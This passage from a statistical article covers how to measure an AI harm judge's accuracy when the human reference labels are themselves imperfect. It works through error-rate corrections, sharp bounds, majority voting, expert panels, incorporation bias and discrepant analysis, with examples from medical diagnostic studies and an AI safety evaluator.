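The paper writes these as a matrix equation and inverts the matrix, which is possible unless the labeller flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. The observed shares are 4.1925% and 5.0575%, which give *a* = 4.5% and *b* = 4.75%. Dividing *a* by the corrected harm rate, 5%, gives the judge's sensitivity, 90%. Dividing *b* by the harmless share, 95%, gives its false-alarm rate, 5%. This is Staquet's correction in another notation, and it makes the same assumption of independence, which the appendix states.

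The appendix also splits the variance of the corrected estimate of a model's accuracy or harm rate into three parts. One comes from the sample of outputs, and the other two come from the estimates of the labeller's error rates. Collecting more ordinary labels shrinks only the first part. In the running example, suppose the researcher estimated those error rates from 100 outputs known to be harmful and 100 known to be harmless. Even with unlimited ordinary labels, the approximate 95% interval for the harm rate would run from 1.3% to 8.7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the labeller's error rate on harmless outputs from only 100 of them.

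According to the paper's appendix, if the labellers' reliability is unknown, one imperfect label per output generally can't determine the true rate without further assumptions, repeated labels or adjudication. The paper didn't test its correction for human error on real labels. Its experiments use multiple-choice exams with answer keys, and it does not fully model noise in human labels, according to its limitations section.

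### What remains without independence

As conditional independence is seldom exactly true, it is useful to know what a validation can establish without it. For the running example, simple counting is enough. The researcher knows the labeller's error rates and therefore knows how many labels of each kind are wrong, though not which ones:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 450 | 50 |
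| Truly harmless | 285 | 9,215 |
| Flagged by the judge | 419.25 | 505.75 |

The judge's sensitivity depends on how many of the 500 truly harmful outputs it flagged. In the worst case, its 419.25 flags in the left-hand column include all 285 harmless outputs there, and none of its flags in the right-hand column is on a harmful output. It then caught 134.25 of the 500 harmful outputs, or 27%. In the best case, all 419.25 flags on the left are on harmful outputs, and the judge also flagged all 50 on the right that the labeller missed, so it caught 469.25, or 94%.

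The judge flags 925 outputs, so each additional harmful output it catches means one fewer false alarm. In the worst case it has 790.75 false alarms and a specificity of 91.7%, and in the best case 455.75 and 95.2%. The possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity therefore lie on a straight line from (27%, 91.7%) to (94%, 95.2%). This line includes the true values, 90% and 95%, but also those of a judge that misses most harmful outputs. A larger sample cannot distinguish these judges, because they all produce the same table.

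Obradović proves that this method gives *sharp* bounds, meaning the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow. Earlier work had sketched separate ranges for sensitivity and specificity. Obradović adds the line that connects them, which can greatly narrow the range of corrected harm rates. In the running example, every point on the line gives a corrected harm rate of 5% for the same mix of outputs. Ignoring the line and combining any sensitivity from 27% to 94% with any specificity from 91.7% to 95.2% would give harm rates from 1% to 20%.

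For a different mix of outputs, the points on the line no longer give the same harm rate. If the same judge flagged 22% of a new model's outputs, the harm rate could be from 19% to 74%. It would be 20% if the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 95%, but the validation can't rule out the other points on the line.

The bounds allow for a judge that is better than its labeller, which an ordinary validation can never show. In one of Obradović's examples, a new test is compared with a reference test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Each test is positive for half the patients, and the two tests agree on 90% of patients. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be as low as 80% or as high as 100%.

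All these bounds require the labeller's exact error rates, but Obradović also covers the case where researchers know only a range. The researchers calculate the bounds for every combination of error rates in the range and keep every value that at least one combination allows. In the running example, if the researcher knows the labeller's sensitivity exactly but knows only that the specificity is between 96% and 98%, the judge's sensitivity could be anything from 9% to 100%. If the researcher wrongly assumed a specificity of 98%, the bounds would be 38% to 79% and would exclude the true value. Using bounds therefore avoids mistaken assumptions about shared errors, but the bounds can still be wrong if the researcher is mistaken about the labeller's error rates.

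The same kind of calculation can also estimate apparent accuracy from true accuracy. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic models scored against labels from a language model. It calculates the best and worst cases for apparent sensitivity and specificity, and the gap between them is the error that label noise alone could cause. A team could do this before collecting any labels, to check whether its labellers are accurate enough to make the validation worthwhile.

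### Assuming that the judge tends to repeat the labeller's errors

Researchers can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about shared errors. Valenstein had discussed tests with "highly correlated" errors without defining the term, and in his numerical example the new test repeated every error of the reference. Obradović replaces this with a weaker and more precise condition, the *tendency to wrongly agree*. It holds for patients with a disease if the new test misses at least half of the cases that the reference misses, and for healthy patients if the new test repeats at least half of the reference's false alarms. Researchers can assume the condition for either group or both.

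For a harm judge, the condition for harmful outputs means that the judge catches no more than 25 of the 50 that the labeller missed. The condition for harmless outputs means that it flags at least 142.5 of the 285 that the labeller wrongly flagged, so no more than 276.75 of its flags in the "harmful" column can be correct. Under both conditions, the judge catches at most 276.75 + 25 = 301.75 harmful outputs, or 60%. The next table gives the resulting bounds on sensitivity for the two judges in the running example, each of which truly catches 90% of harmful outputs:

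| Assumption | Judge with independent errors | Judge with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% to 94% | 80% to 100% |
| Tends to repeat the labeller's misses | 27% to 89% | 80% to 95% |
| Tends to repeat misses and false alarms | 27% to 60% | 80% to 95% |

The assumption works well for the judge that shares the labeller's errors. That judge repeats 36.5 of the 50 misses and 250 of the 285 false alarms, so both conditions are true and the bounds contain 90%. The bounds are also fairly narrow because the judge agrees with the labeller so often. Staquet's correction had given 151% for this judge.

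Both conditions are false for the judge with independent errors. It catches 45 of the 50 harmful outputs that the labeller missed and repeats only about 14 of the 285 false alarms. The narrower bounds exclude its true sensitivity, and the stricter pair of conditions excludes it by 30 points. The researcher can't tell from the table of labels that these bounds are wrong, because a judge with a sensitivity of 60% or less could have produced the same table.

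There are good reasons to expect judges and labellers to share some errors, but Obradović's condition requires the judge to repeat at least half of the labeller's errors of a given kind. A judge that repeated 30% of the labeller's false alarms would not meet it, even though that is six times as many as independence would give in the running example. To justify the condition, a researcher has to explain why whatever misled the labeller would usually mislead the judge too. The condition may be reasonable if most of the labeller's false alarms come from misreading an ambiguous sentence in the policy and the judge works from the same text, but not if they come from fatigue.

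### A COVID-19 test that missed more infections than reported

Obradović applies the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 that was the most widely used in the United States. The FDA required manufacturers to compare such tests with PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material. The final study tested 460 people within seven days of their first symptoms:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
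|---|---|---|
| Antigen test positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen test negative | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test missed 18 of the 117 people with a positive PCR result, an apparent false-negative rate of 15.4%. The rate in an interim analysis was 8.3%, and this figure continued to circulate. Both rates are calculated as if PCR finds every infection.

Obradović instead assumes that PCR has a sensitivity of 90% and never gives a false positive. The 90% comes from studies of people who tested negative at first and positive soon afterwards. In one of these studies, researchers retested the original negative samples with three other PCR tests and estimated a sensitivity of 90.3%. The assumption of perfect specificity rests on laboratory evidence that PCR does not react to other viruses.

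Under these assumptions, the 117 positive PCR results represent 90% of all infections, so 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13 of them. The antigen test certainly detected 99 infections. It may also have detected up to five of the 13 that PCR missed, because five people had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR result. It therefore missed between 26 and 31 of the 130 infections, a false-negative rate of 20% to 23.9%, which is 2.4 to 2.9 times the interim figure. The FDA had granted emergency authorisation to tests with an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, which is the highest sensitivity these bounds allow. The bounds don't include sampling error, but Obradović can still reject the published combination of 84.6% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity at the 5% significance level.

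Obradović also assumes that the two tests tend to wrongly agree on infected people. PCR usually misses an infection because the swab picked up no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place would probably miss it too. The assumption makes no difference in this study. It implies that the antigen test detected at most half of the 13 infections that PCR missed, or 6.5, but the data had already limited that number to five. It helps in an independent study of 877 people without symptoms, where it narrows the range for the false-negative rate from 29–38% to 33–38%.

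The data from the 460 patients also show how bounds can expose a false assumption of independence. If PCR never gives a false positive and the two tests' errors are independent, the antigen test's apparent sensitivity of 84.6% is correct, and it should have detected about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed. But only five people had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR result. So either the two tests share errors or the assumed accuracy of PCR is wrong. Staquet's correction suggests the same problem, because it gives the antigen test a specificity of 102%.

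The range for the antigen test is about four points wide, and the range for the judge in the running example is 67 points wide. The main reason is that PCR supposedly gives no false positives, so everyone who tests positive by PCR is infected. If the labeller in the running example never flagged a harmless output but missed 50 harmful ones, the bounds on the judge's sensitivity would shrink to between 81% and 91%. If the labeller caught every harmful output but flagged 285 harmless ones, the bounds would shrink only to between 36% and 93%.

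## Do majority votes, composite rules and expert panels give a sound reference?

Researchers can learn far more about a judge from labels with few false alarms than from labels with many. A team can get such labels without better labellers by having several people label each output and combining their answers. Medical researchers combine results in two main ways. A *composite reference* applies a fixed rule, such as "harmful if any labeller says so". The members of an expert panel study the evidence and decide each case without a fixed rule.

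### Three rules for three labellers

Suppose three people label the running example. Each has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and one person's mistakes are unrelated to the others' and to the judge's. The team can count an output as harmful if any of the three flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

Under the "any" rule, the combined label misses a harmful output only if all three people miss it, which happens with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the sensitivity is 99.9%. But a harmless output passes only if all three pass it, so the specificity is 0.97³, or 91.3%. A majority vote has a sensitivity of 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³, or about 0.26%. If all three have to agree that an output is harmful, the sensitivity falls to 0.9³ = 72.9%, and false alarms almost disappear.

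| Reference | Its sensitivity / specificity | Labelled harm rate | Judge's apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 90% / 97% | 7.35% | 57.0% / 94.5% |
| Any says harmful | 99.9% / 91.3% | 13.3% | 36.9% / 95.0% |
| Majority | 97.2% / 99.7% | 5.1% | 85.8% / 94.9% |
| All say harmful | 72.9% / nearly 100% | 3.6% | 89.9% / 93.8% |

The "any" rule, which counts an output as harmful if any of the three labellers flags it, catches practically every harmful output. It still makes the judge look worse than a single labeller's labels do, because it includes the false alarms of all three people. There are about 830 of these, more than the 500 real harms. A majority vote reduces the false alarms from 285 for one labeller to 25.

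The best rule depends on which figure is being estimated. False alarms in the reference lower the judge's apparent sensitivity, so unanimity gives the most accurate estimate of sensitivity. Missed harms lower apparent specificity, so the "any" rule gives the most accurate estimate of specificity. The labelled harm rate is right when false alarms and misses are equal in number, and the majority vote comes closest here, with 25 false alarms and 14 misses.

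The harm rate also matters. The next table keeps the same judge and labellers and gives the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity for two other mixes of outputs:

| Reference | 1% of outputs harmful | 50% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Any says harmful | 13.8% / 95.0% | 83.2% / 94.9% |
| Majority | 72.0% / 95.0% | 89.8% / 92.7% |
| All say harmful | 89.7% / 94.8% | 90.0% / 76.9% |

On the set where half the outputs are harmful, requiring a unanimous vote to label an output harmful makes a judge with 95% specificity appear to wrongly flag almost a quarter of harmless outputs, because about 1,355 harms that at least one person missed count as harmless. When only 1% of outputs are harmful, even the majority vote understates the judge's sensitivity by 18 percentage points. A team that found majority labels adequate on a balanced benchmark therefore can't assume they will be adequate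 for ordinary traffic.

### Strict and broad references in medicine

Medical researchers have advocated composite references, reasoning that several imperfect tests together should be more accurate than one. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined the rule that a patient has the disease if at least one test is positive, and derived formulas for the rule's sensitivity and specificity. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* warns that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate, and that the resulting estimates vary with prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies.

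In the running example, the judge's apparent sensitivity under the "any" rule falls from 57% with one labeller to 45% with two, 37% with three and 28% with five. Each new labeller finds a few more of the remaining harms but also adds a couple of hundred false alarms. If the labellers never flagged a harmless output, every additional labeller would improve the reference.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of Xpert, a rapid test for the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA. Some studies compared it with a strict reference, culture, and others with a broad composite that could include symptoms, tissue examination, culture, other DNA tests and the patient's response to treatment.

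| Reference | Studies | Xpert's pooled sensitivity | Xpert's pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 21 | 84% | 91% |
| Composite | 15 | 79% | 98% |

Lymph nodes contain few bacteria, so culture misses infections, which makes Xpert's specificity look too low. The composite reference catches more infections but may also include people who don't have tuberculosis, which makes Xpert's sensitivity look too low. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that using both references gives a more credible range.

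The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap widely (77% to 90% against culture, 69% to 86% against the composites) and the composites differed between studies. An earlier meta-analysis that the paper cites found differences in the same directions, though the sensitivity difference was only about two percentage points.

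A team with three labels per output can apply the same idea to a harm judge without new labels. It can estimate the judge's sensitivity from the outputs that all three people flagged and its specificity from those that nobody flagged. In the running example, the estimates are 89.9% and 95.0%, both almost exactly right. Correcting the judge's flag rate of 9.25% with these values gives a harm rate of 5.0%, which is also right.

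However, this only works if all harmful outputs are equally hard to recognise. Take the earlier case of 400 blatant harms, which everyone catches, and 100 subtle ones, of which the judge and each labeller independently catch a random half. All three labellers will flag the 400 blatant harms but only about 12 of the subtle ones. The judge catches about 98% of the harms that all three flag, although its true sensitivity is 90%. Unanimous labels are reliable partly because they come from easy cases, and a judge also does better on easy cases. The same may be true of culture, if bacteria grow in the same samples in which Xpert most easily detects their DNA. Xpert's sensitivity of 84% would then be too high.

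### Mistakes that more votes leave in place

The figures for majority voting assumed that each labeller makes different mistakes. Now let a third of each person's false alarms come from a misreading of the policy that all of them share. Each person still flags 285 harmless outputs, but 95 of these are the same for everybody. Three people's votes reduce the other false alarms to about 11 and leave all 95 in place, so the reference contains about 106 false alarms instead of 25. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then about 75%:

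| Labellers voting | Apparent sensitivity, unrelated mistakes | Apparent sensitivity, a third of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Very many | 90.0% | 76.4% |

Five labellers are enough to bring the estimate within half a point of the truth when their mistakes are unrelated. Voting removes only the mistakes that differ between labellers, so with the shared misreading, no number of labellers can raise the estimate above about 76%. Requiring unanimity does not help either. Apparent sensitivity is then 72%, because the rule keeps the 95 wrong labels, on which everyone agrees, and drops many of the right ones. Re-checking only disputed outputs would also miss those 95 labels, because no one disputes them.

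A judge may share the misreading. Suppose its true accuracy stays the same, but its false alarms include all 95 of these outputs. Measured against the majority of three, it then appears 90% sensitive, while a judge that is never wrong appears only 82% sensitive. A team comparing the two on sensitivity would choose the one that misreads the policy.

If most people get a certain kind of output wrong, voting makes the labels worse. In the earlier example of 100 requests like the one for a pirated film, one labeller would wrongly pass 75 on average, a majority of three 84, and a majority of nine 95. If each labeller has an even chance of catching a harm, as with the 100 subtle ones above, the majority still misses half, so the reference's sensitivity stays at 90% instead of rising to 97.2%.

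Labellers' backgrounds can also create shared mistakes. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 crowd workers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy claims and three other categories. The paper finds that characteristics such as the workers' political views shaped their labels. Twenty-four of the workers were men, and only two of the 34 were under 35. More votes from the same pool would give a more precise estimate of that pool's majority opinion, which another pool might not share.

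Better instructions can remove a misreading that more votes would leave in place. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts themselves, first with vague instructions and then with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had also written the new instructions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other annotators. But the paper also reports that the clearer instructions improved the work of crowd workers, who had no part in writing them.

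### How expert panels decide

A composite rule is transparent and treats every case alike, but it can't take account of unusual circumstances as a panel can. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) describe this flexibility as the advantage of panels, because doctors also interpret each result in light of all the others. But they note that panels take a lot of time, and that their decisions are more subjective and may be harder to reproduce.

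One review covered 81 medical studies that had used panels. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 used two members and 18 used three. The reviewers consider these numbers low, since researchers turn to panels when the diagnosis is difficult. Panels made joint decisions in a meeting in 51 studies, while 17 studies combined individual verdicts. By this standard, many validations of harm judges already use a small panel. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, for example, two annotators settled their disagreements by discussion.

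One clear advantage of discussion over voting is that labellers can share knowledge the others lack. If only one of three labellers knows that a chemical in a recipe is toxic, that labeller would be outvoted but may persuade the others in a discussion. A confident labeller who is wrong may also persuade them. Bertens and colleagues say that panel members' influence on each other can be beneficial or harmful, and that more research is needed to choose between joint and individual decisions.

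In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) had three experts individually assess 11 patients with suspected dementia, using records that included two years of follow-up. The experts then met to discuss the cases on which they differed, and a facilitator made sure that everyone could speak. Average consensus rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after it. The experts' average confidence in their diagnoses was 85% both times.

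The rise in consensus is weak evidence that the diagnoses improved, because the meeting aimed to reach consensus and the study had no independent way to check the result. With only 11 patients, the study tested whether the procedure was practical. Recording individual verdicts before the discussion is still useful for harm labels, because it lets a team measure how often labellers agree on their own and how many labels the discussion changes. Three matching labels given after a discussion are no longer three independent opinions.

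Other researchers avoid discussion altogether. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three doctors reviewed each patient's records without seeing each other's diagnoses, to prevent group pressure or the influence of a strong personality. The final diagnosis was the one that at least two doctors chose, and they could also answer "indeterminate".

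Experts may still disagree on difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues asked specialists in two fields of political science to label 20 texts from each. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that had produced the least disagreement among AI models, but only 60% of the time on those that had produced the most. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement.

### What if the panel isn't sure?

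Of the 58 studies in the review that described their categories, 33 required panels to give a definite answer, "present" or "absent", and the other 25 let them use several levels of certainty.

Forcing a panel to choose when it is unsure can distort the results. In the running example, suppose a panel is certain and correct about 9,600 outputs, 220 of them harmful. It gives each of the remaining 400 a 70% chance of being harmful, and 280 of them are. If the panel has to choose, it labels all 400 harmful, including the 120 that are harmless. The labelled harm rate rises to 6.2%, and the judge's apparent sensitivity falls to 74%.

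Bertens and colleagues recommend recording how certain the panel is, so that researchers can give doubtful cases less weight. If each of the 400 doubtful outputs counts as 0.7 of a harmful one, the estimated harm rate is exactly 5%. But the judge's apparent sensitivity rises only to 76%, far below the true 90%, because the doubtful outputs it flagged are much more likely to be harmful than those it passed, but all get the same weight. Certainty ratings can therefore correct the harm rate without correcting the judge's measured accuracy.

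### When the panel sees the result under test

Panels usually work from a file of evidence. If the file includes the result of the test under study, the panel may rely on that result, and the test will then seem more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*.

This is most obvious when the judge's verdict is part of a fixed rule. Suppose a team counts an output as harmful if the judge or any labeller flags it. Every output the judge flags is then harmful by definition, so the judge can't raise a false alarm and its apparent specificity is 100%. If the team instead counts an output as harmful only if the judge and every labeller flag it, the judge can't miss a harmful output and its apparent sensitivity is 100%. A judge that flagged outputs at random would get the same figures.

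Some medical studies have measured a test against a composite that includes the test's own result. One of the tuberculosis studies did this with Xpert. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* simulated studies that reassess the 14-3-3 protein test, which helps doctors diagnose Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Autopsy gives a certain answer but is available for only a few patients, while the composite standard for living patients includes the protein test itself. Both problems distorted the estimates of the test's accuracy.

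The bias may not always be large. *Bias in the physical examination of patients with lumbar radiculopathy*, a study of back patients that used the doctors' final diagnosis as its reference, cites a systematic review that found no significant effect of incorporation bias or composite references. But the review averaged over many medical studies, and how much a panel relies on one result probably depends on its other evidence. Someone labelling a chatbot's answer often has only the answer, the policy and, if the team shows it, the judge's verdict.

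Showing labellers the judge's verdict matters even if they don't follow it often. In the next table, three people vote on the running example after seeing the verdict. Each adopts the verdict on a random share of the outputs and decides independently on the rest.

| Share of outputs on which each labeller adopts the verdict | Labelled harm rate | Judge's apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
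| None | 5.1% | 85.8% / 94.9% |
| A fifth | 5.6% | 90.0% / 95.5% |
| Half | 7.2% | 96.2% / 97.5% |

When each labeller follows the judge half the time, both of the judge's apparent figures are above their true values of 90% and 95%. Voting can't remove this influence, because all three labellers have seen the same verdict. The sensitivity in the middle row is correct only because the labellers' deference happens to offset their own false alarms.

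Bertens and colleagues point out that hiding the test result also leaves the panel with less information, so it may make more mistakes. A judge's explanation that nitazenes are opioids could have helped the annotator who apparently took them for a chemical weapon. In the review, 23 studies withheld the test result from the panel, and 21 gave the panel all the information.

*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (Taylor, Mallett and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned trial comparing MRI with ultrasound for detecting Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation. Panels review six months of each patient's history, including both scans. Doctors will already have used the scan results to choose treatments. The panels record how confident they are in each test's findings so that the researchers can assess incorporation bias afterwards. Since the main aim is to compare the two scans,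 the bias may partly cancel if the panels rely on both about equally. Menten and Lesaffre found that an imperfect reference strongly distorted differences between two tests only when it shared errors with one test and not the other. The same imbalance arises when a team shows its labellers one AI judge's verdicts and then compares that judge with another.

In *staged unblinding*, the panel first decides without the result under test, then sees the result and decides again. This keeps the benefit of the extra information and makes its influence visible. Only two of the 81 studies in the review used this procedure. For a harm judge, the team would store each labeller's first answer, reveal the judge's verdict and reasons, and ask for a second answer. It should validate the judge against the first answers. The changes between the two answers show how much the verdict influences people, but not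 whether they corrected a mistake or deferred to the judge. To find that out, someone who doesn't know the judge's verdict would have to examine the changed labels.

Readers can only allow for these effects if a study describes its procedure. Bertens and colleagues found key information missing in 67 of the 81 studies (83%). Only 29 reported how the panel handled disagreements, and reporting had not improved over time despite published guidelines. The word "consensus" was often unclear, because it could mean a particular way of reaching agreement or just that a panel had made the diagnosis. Similar gaps occur in research on AI. Wang and colleagues state in one place that each post received five labels and in another that three workers labelled it. Their other figures fit three labels per post, since 34 workers labelled about 88 posts each and there were 1,000 posts in total.

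### Why models agree more with a majority than with individuals

Nakamura and colleagues also measured how majority voting affects agreement between people and AI models. The three authors and 13 models classified 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, under the same instructions. On average, alpha was 0.08 higher between a model and the authors' majority label than between a model and a single author. Alpha rose by almost as much, 0.07, when the models' majority label was compared with a single author's label.

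Nakamura and colleagues infer that part of the disagreement between people and models comes from variation between individuals, which voting among either the people or the models reduces. This agrees with the calculations for unrelated mistakes. In the running example, the judge's kappa is 0.46 against one labeller and 0.58 against the majority vote of three, although neither the judge nor any labeller has changed.

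The increase can mislead anyone who uses human agreement as a standard for the judge. In the running example, two labellers have a kappa of 0.53 with each other, and the judge has a kappa of 0.58 with the majority. These figures don't show that the judge agrees with people better than they agree among themselves, because only the judge is compared with a majority. A fourth labeller, as accurate as the other three, would have a kappa of 0.68 with the same majority, well above the judge's.

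Higher agreement with a majority doesn't show that the majority is right. Nakamura and colleagues themselves warn of this, because a vote can override a minority reading that is just as defensible. A vote can also preserve a common mistake. If a third of the labellers' false alarms come from a shared misreading, the kappa of a judge with independent errors rises from 0.46 with one labeller to 0.55 with the majority. For an equally accurate judge that repeats the misreading, kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.68. Kappa increases by about 0.1 in both cases, so a team can't tell from the increase which of the two judges it has.

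## What goes wrong when only some of the labels are checked again?

Three labels per output cost three times as much as one, so a team may prefer to label everything once and spend the rest of its budget on doubtful cases. The obvious candidates are the outputs on which the judge and the labeller disagree, because one of them must be wrong. In *discrepant analysis*, a team re-checks only these outputs and then recalculates the judge's accuracy. In the running example, the judge with independent errors disagrees with the labeller on about 822 of the 10,000 outputs, so a specialist could re-check them all for about a twelfth of the cost of relabelling the whole set.

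### Why the judge's figures can't fall

Write the four cells of an ordinary validation as letters:

| | Labeller marks harmful | Labeller marks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | a | b |
| Judge passes | c | d |

The apparent sensitivity is a ÷ (a + c) and the apparent specificity is d ÷ (b + d). The reviewer sees only the outputs in b and c. If the reviewer decides that an output in b is harmful after all, it moves to a, and a false alarm becomes a correct detection. If the reviewer decides that an output in c is harmless, it moves to d, and a missed harm becomes a correct pass. Let x outputs move from b to a, and y from c to d. Then

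apparent sensitivity = (a + x) ÷ (a + x + c − y)

apparent specificity = (d + y) ÷ (d + y + b − x)

Nothing can move out of a or d, because nobody looks there. The judge's successes can therefore only increase and its errors can only decrease, so both figures rise or stay level. This is true even if the reviewer is incompetent. The next table compares a reviewer who tosses a coin for each disputed output with one who is always right:

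| Judge (truly 90% / 95%) | First labels | Coin-toss re-check | Perfect re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 57.0% / 94.5% | 81.0% / 97.2% | 91.2% / 95.1% |
| Shared errors | 93.4% / 97.4% | 97.1% / 98.7% | 98.1% / 97.6% |

The method is appealing because, when errors are independent, a perfect re-check brings the judge's measured sensitivity from 57.0% to within about a point of the truth (first row). But the coin flip also raises it by 24 points, so an increase is not evidence that the re-check corrected anything.

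In the second row, the judge and the labeller make the same mistake on 286.5 outputs, and the re-check leaves all of these labels wrong. The judge made 525 errors, but only 238.5 of them remain visible. Its measured sensitivity was already too high before the re-check, and the re-check raises it further even with a perfect reviewer.

When harm is rare, re-checking only some of the labels can also make a useless judge look good at catching it. Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful and that the judge flags half of all outputs at random. It will flag about 150 of the 300 harmless outputs that the labeller wrongly marked as harmful. These are never re-checked, so they count as detections, and the judge appears to catch 97% of harmful outputs, although its specificity of 51% would still reveal that it is useless.

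The repaired labels are also biased against other judges. If a team re-checks only the labels that the judge with shared errors disagrees with, and then scores a perfect judge on the repaired labels, the perfect judge appears to catch only 65% of harmful outputs, while the first judge appears to catch 98%.

### Chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis has a long history in tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. DNA-based tests such as PCR detect infections that older methods miss, and an ordinary validation counts these detections as false alarms. Running a third test on the disputed samples seems a reasonable way to correct this error. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn published an article on discrepant analysis in chlamydia screening in the *Lancet* in 1996.

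Patel, Sachdev and colleagues (2010), in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, used the method to evaluate a cheap PCR test that they had developed in Delhi. They compared it with a fluorescence test, in which a technician counts stained bacteria under a microscope, on samples from 274 women. The two tests disagreed on 28 samples, and a third test, which also uses fluorescence but looks for the bacteria's genetic material, settled those:

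| | Before: infected | Before: not infected | After: infected | After: not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR positive | 59 | 24 | 70 | 13 |
| PCR negative | 4 | 187 | 4 | 187 |

The third test confirmed 11 of the 24 infections that only PCR had found. PCR's reported specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% (93.5% when calculated from the counts), and its sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5%. Patel and colleagues say that specificity might have improved further if they had been able to get follow-up samples from the patients. They were right, because more checks on disputed samples could only have raised it.

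The other 246 samples, on which the two tests agreed, never got a third test. According to the paper, about 30% of clinical samples contain ten or fewer visible bacteria, and the fluorescence test scores these as negative. PCR is more sensitive, but it might also miss some samples with very few bacteria. If five of the 187 women who tested negative on both tests were infected, PCR's sensitivity would be 88.6% instead of 94.5%.

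In another 319 women, Patel and colleagues compared their test with a commercial PCR kit and settled the 15 disagreements by running PCR on two other chlamydia genes. Specificity rose from 95.0% to 98.4%. The deciding test used the same technique as the test being evaluated, so stray chlamydia DNA in a sample could have caused a false positive on both.

In their review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

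### Eighty-four disputed labels at FAR.AI

The same method appears in current work on AI safety. FAR.AI, a research organisation, uses an automated evaluator to decide whether a model's response gave specific, usable help with a dangerous request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) validated this evaluator on 600 responses. Five experts first labelled ten practice examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. They then divided the 600 responses among themselves, so each response got one main label.

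The evaluator disagreed with these labels on 84 responses. It had passed 74 that the experts called harmful and flagged 10 that they called harmless. Reviewers then labelled all 84 again and overturned 18 of the original labels, 16 in the first group and two in the second. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if about 2% of the 516 agreed labels, or ten, were also wrong:

| | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Total errors |
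|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 84 |
| After the re-check | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 66 |
| Ten agreed "harmless" labels also wrong | 68 of 256 (26.6%) | 8 of 344 (2.3%) | 76 |
| Ten agreed "harmful" labels also wrong | 58 of 236 (24.6%) | 18 of 364 (4.9%) | 76 |

Each wrong label among the agreements adds an evaluator error, because the evaluator gave the same wrong answer. The total would therefore be about 76 instead of 66.

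Data in the appendix suggest that 2% is realistic. A second expert labelled 120 of the responses, and Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.80. With 43% of labels harmful, this implies that they disagreed on about 10% of responses. If every response has one correct label, at least 5% of the experts' labels are wrong, or about 30 of the 600. The re-check overturned 18, which leaves about 12 wrong labels among the 516 agreements. Because only 120 responses were labelled twice, the true number could easily be half or twice that, though it is unlikely to be zero.

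For the re-check, Timm and colleagues showed reviewers only the request and the response, without the evaluator's verdict, the original label or the direction of the disagreement. The reviewers therefore couldn't defer to the evaluator or defend a colleague's first answer. The appendix gives the error rates from before and after the re-check, so readers can see how much it changed them.

But blinding doesn't change which responses the reviewers receive. Even if all 84 original labels had been right, reviewers who mislabel 5% of responses would have overturned about four of them, and each change would have removed an evaluator error from the count. Blinding also doesn't help when the evaluator, the first expert and the reviewer would all misjudge the same response. The appendix mentions only disputed responses in the second pass, so the reviewers may have known that every case was contentious.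 Mixing in some responses on which the evaluator and the first expert agreed would have prevented this.

The effect also differs between the models that produced the responses. The experts had labelled five of GPT-5.5's 100 responses harmful, but the evaluator had flagged none of them. Reviewers checked all five again and overturned every label, so the model's labelled harm rate fell from 5% to zero. For Claude Opus 4.7, the experts and the evaluator agreed that all 100 responses were harmless, so nobody checked them again. The corrected labels may well be right for both models, but Opus 4.7's rate could not have risen even if the experts and the evaluator had both missed a harmful response.

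### Letting AI models settle the easy cases

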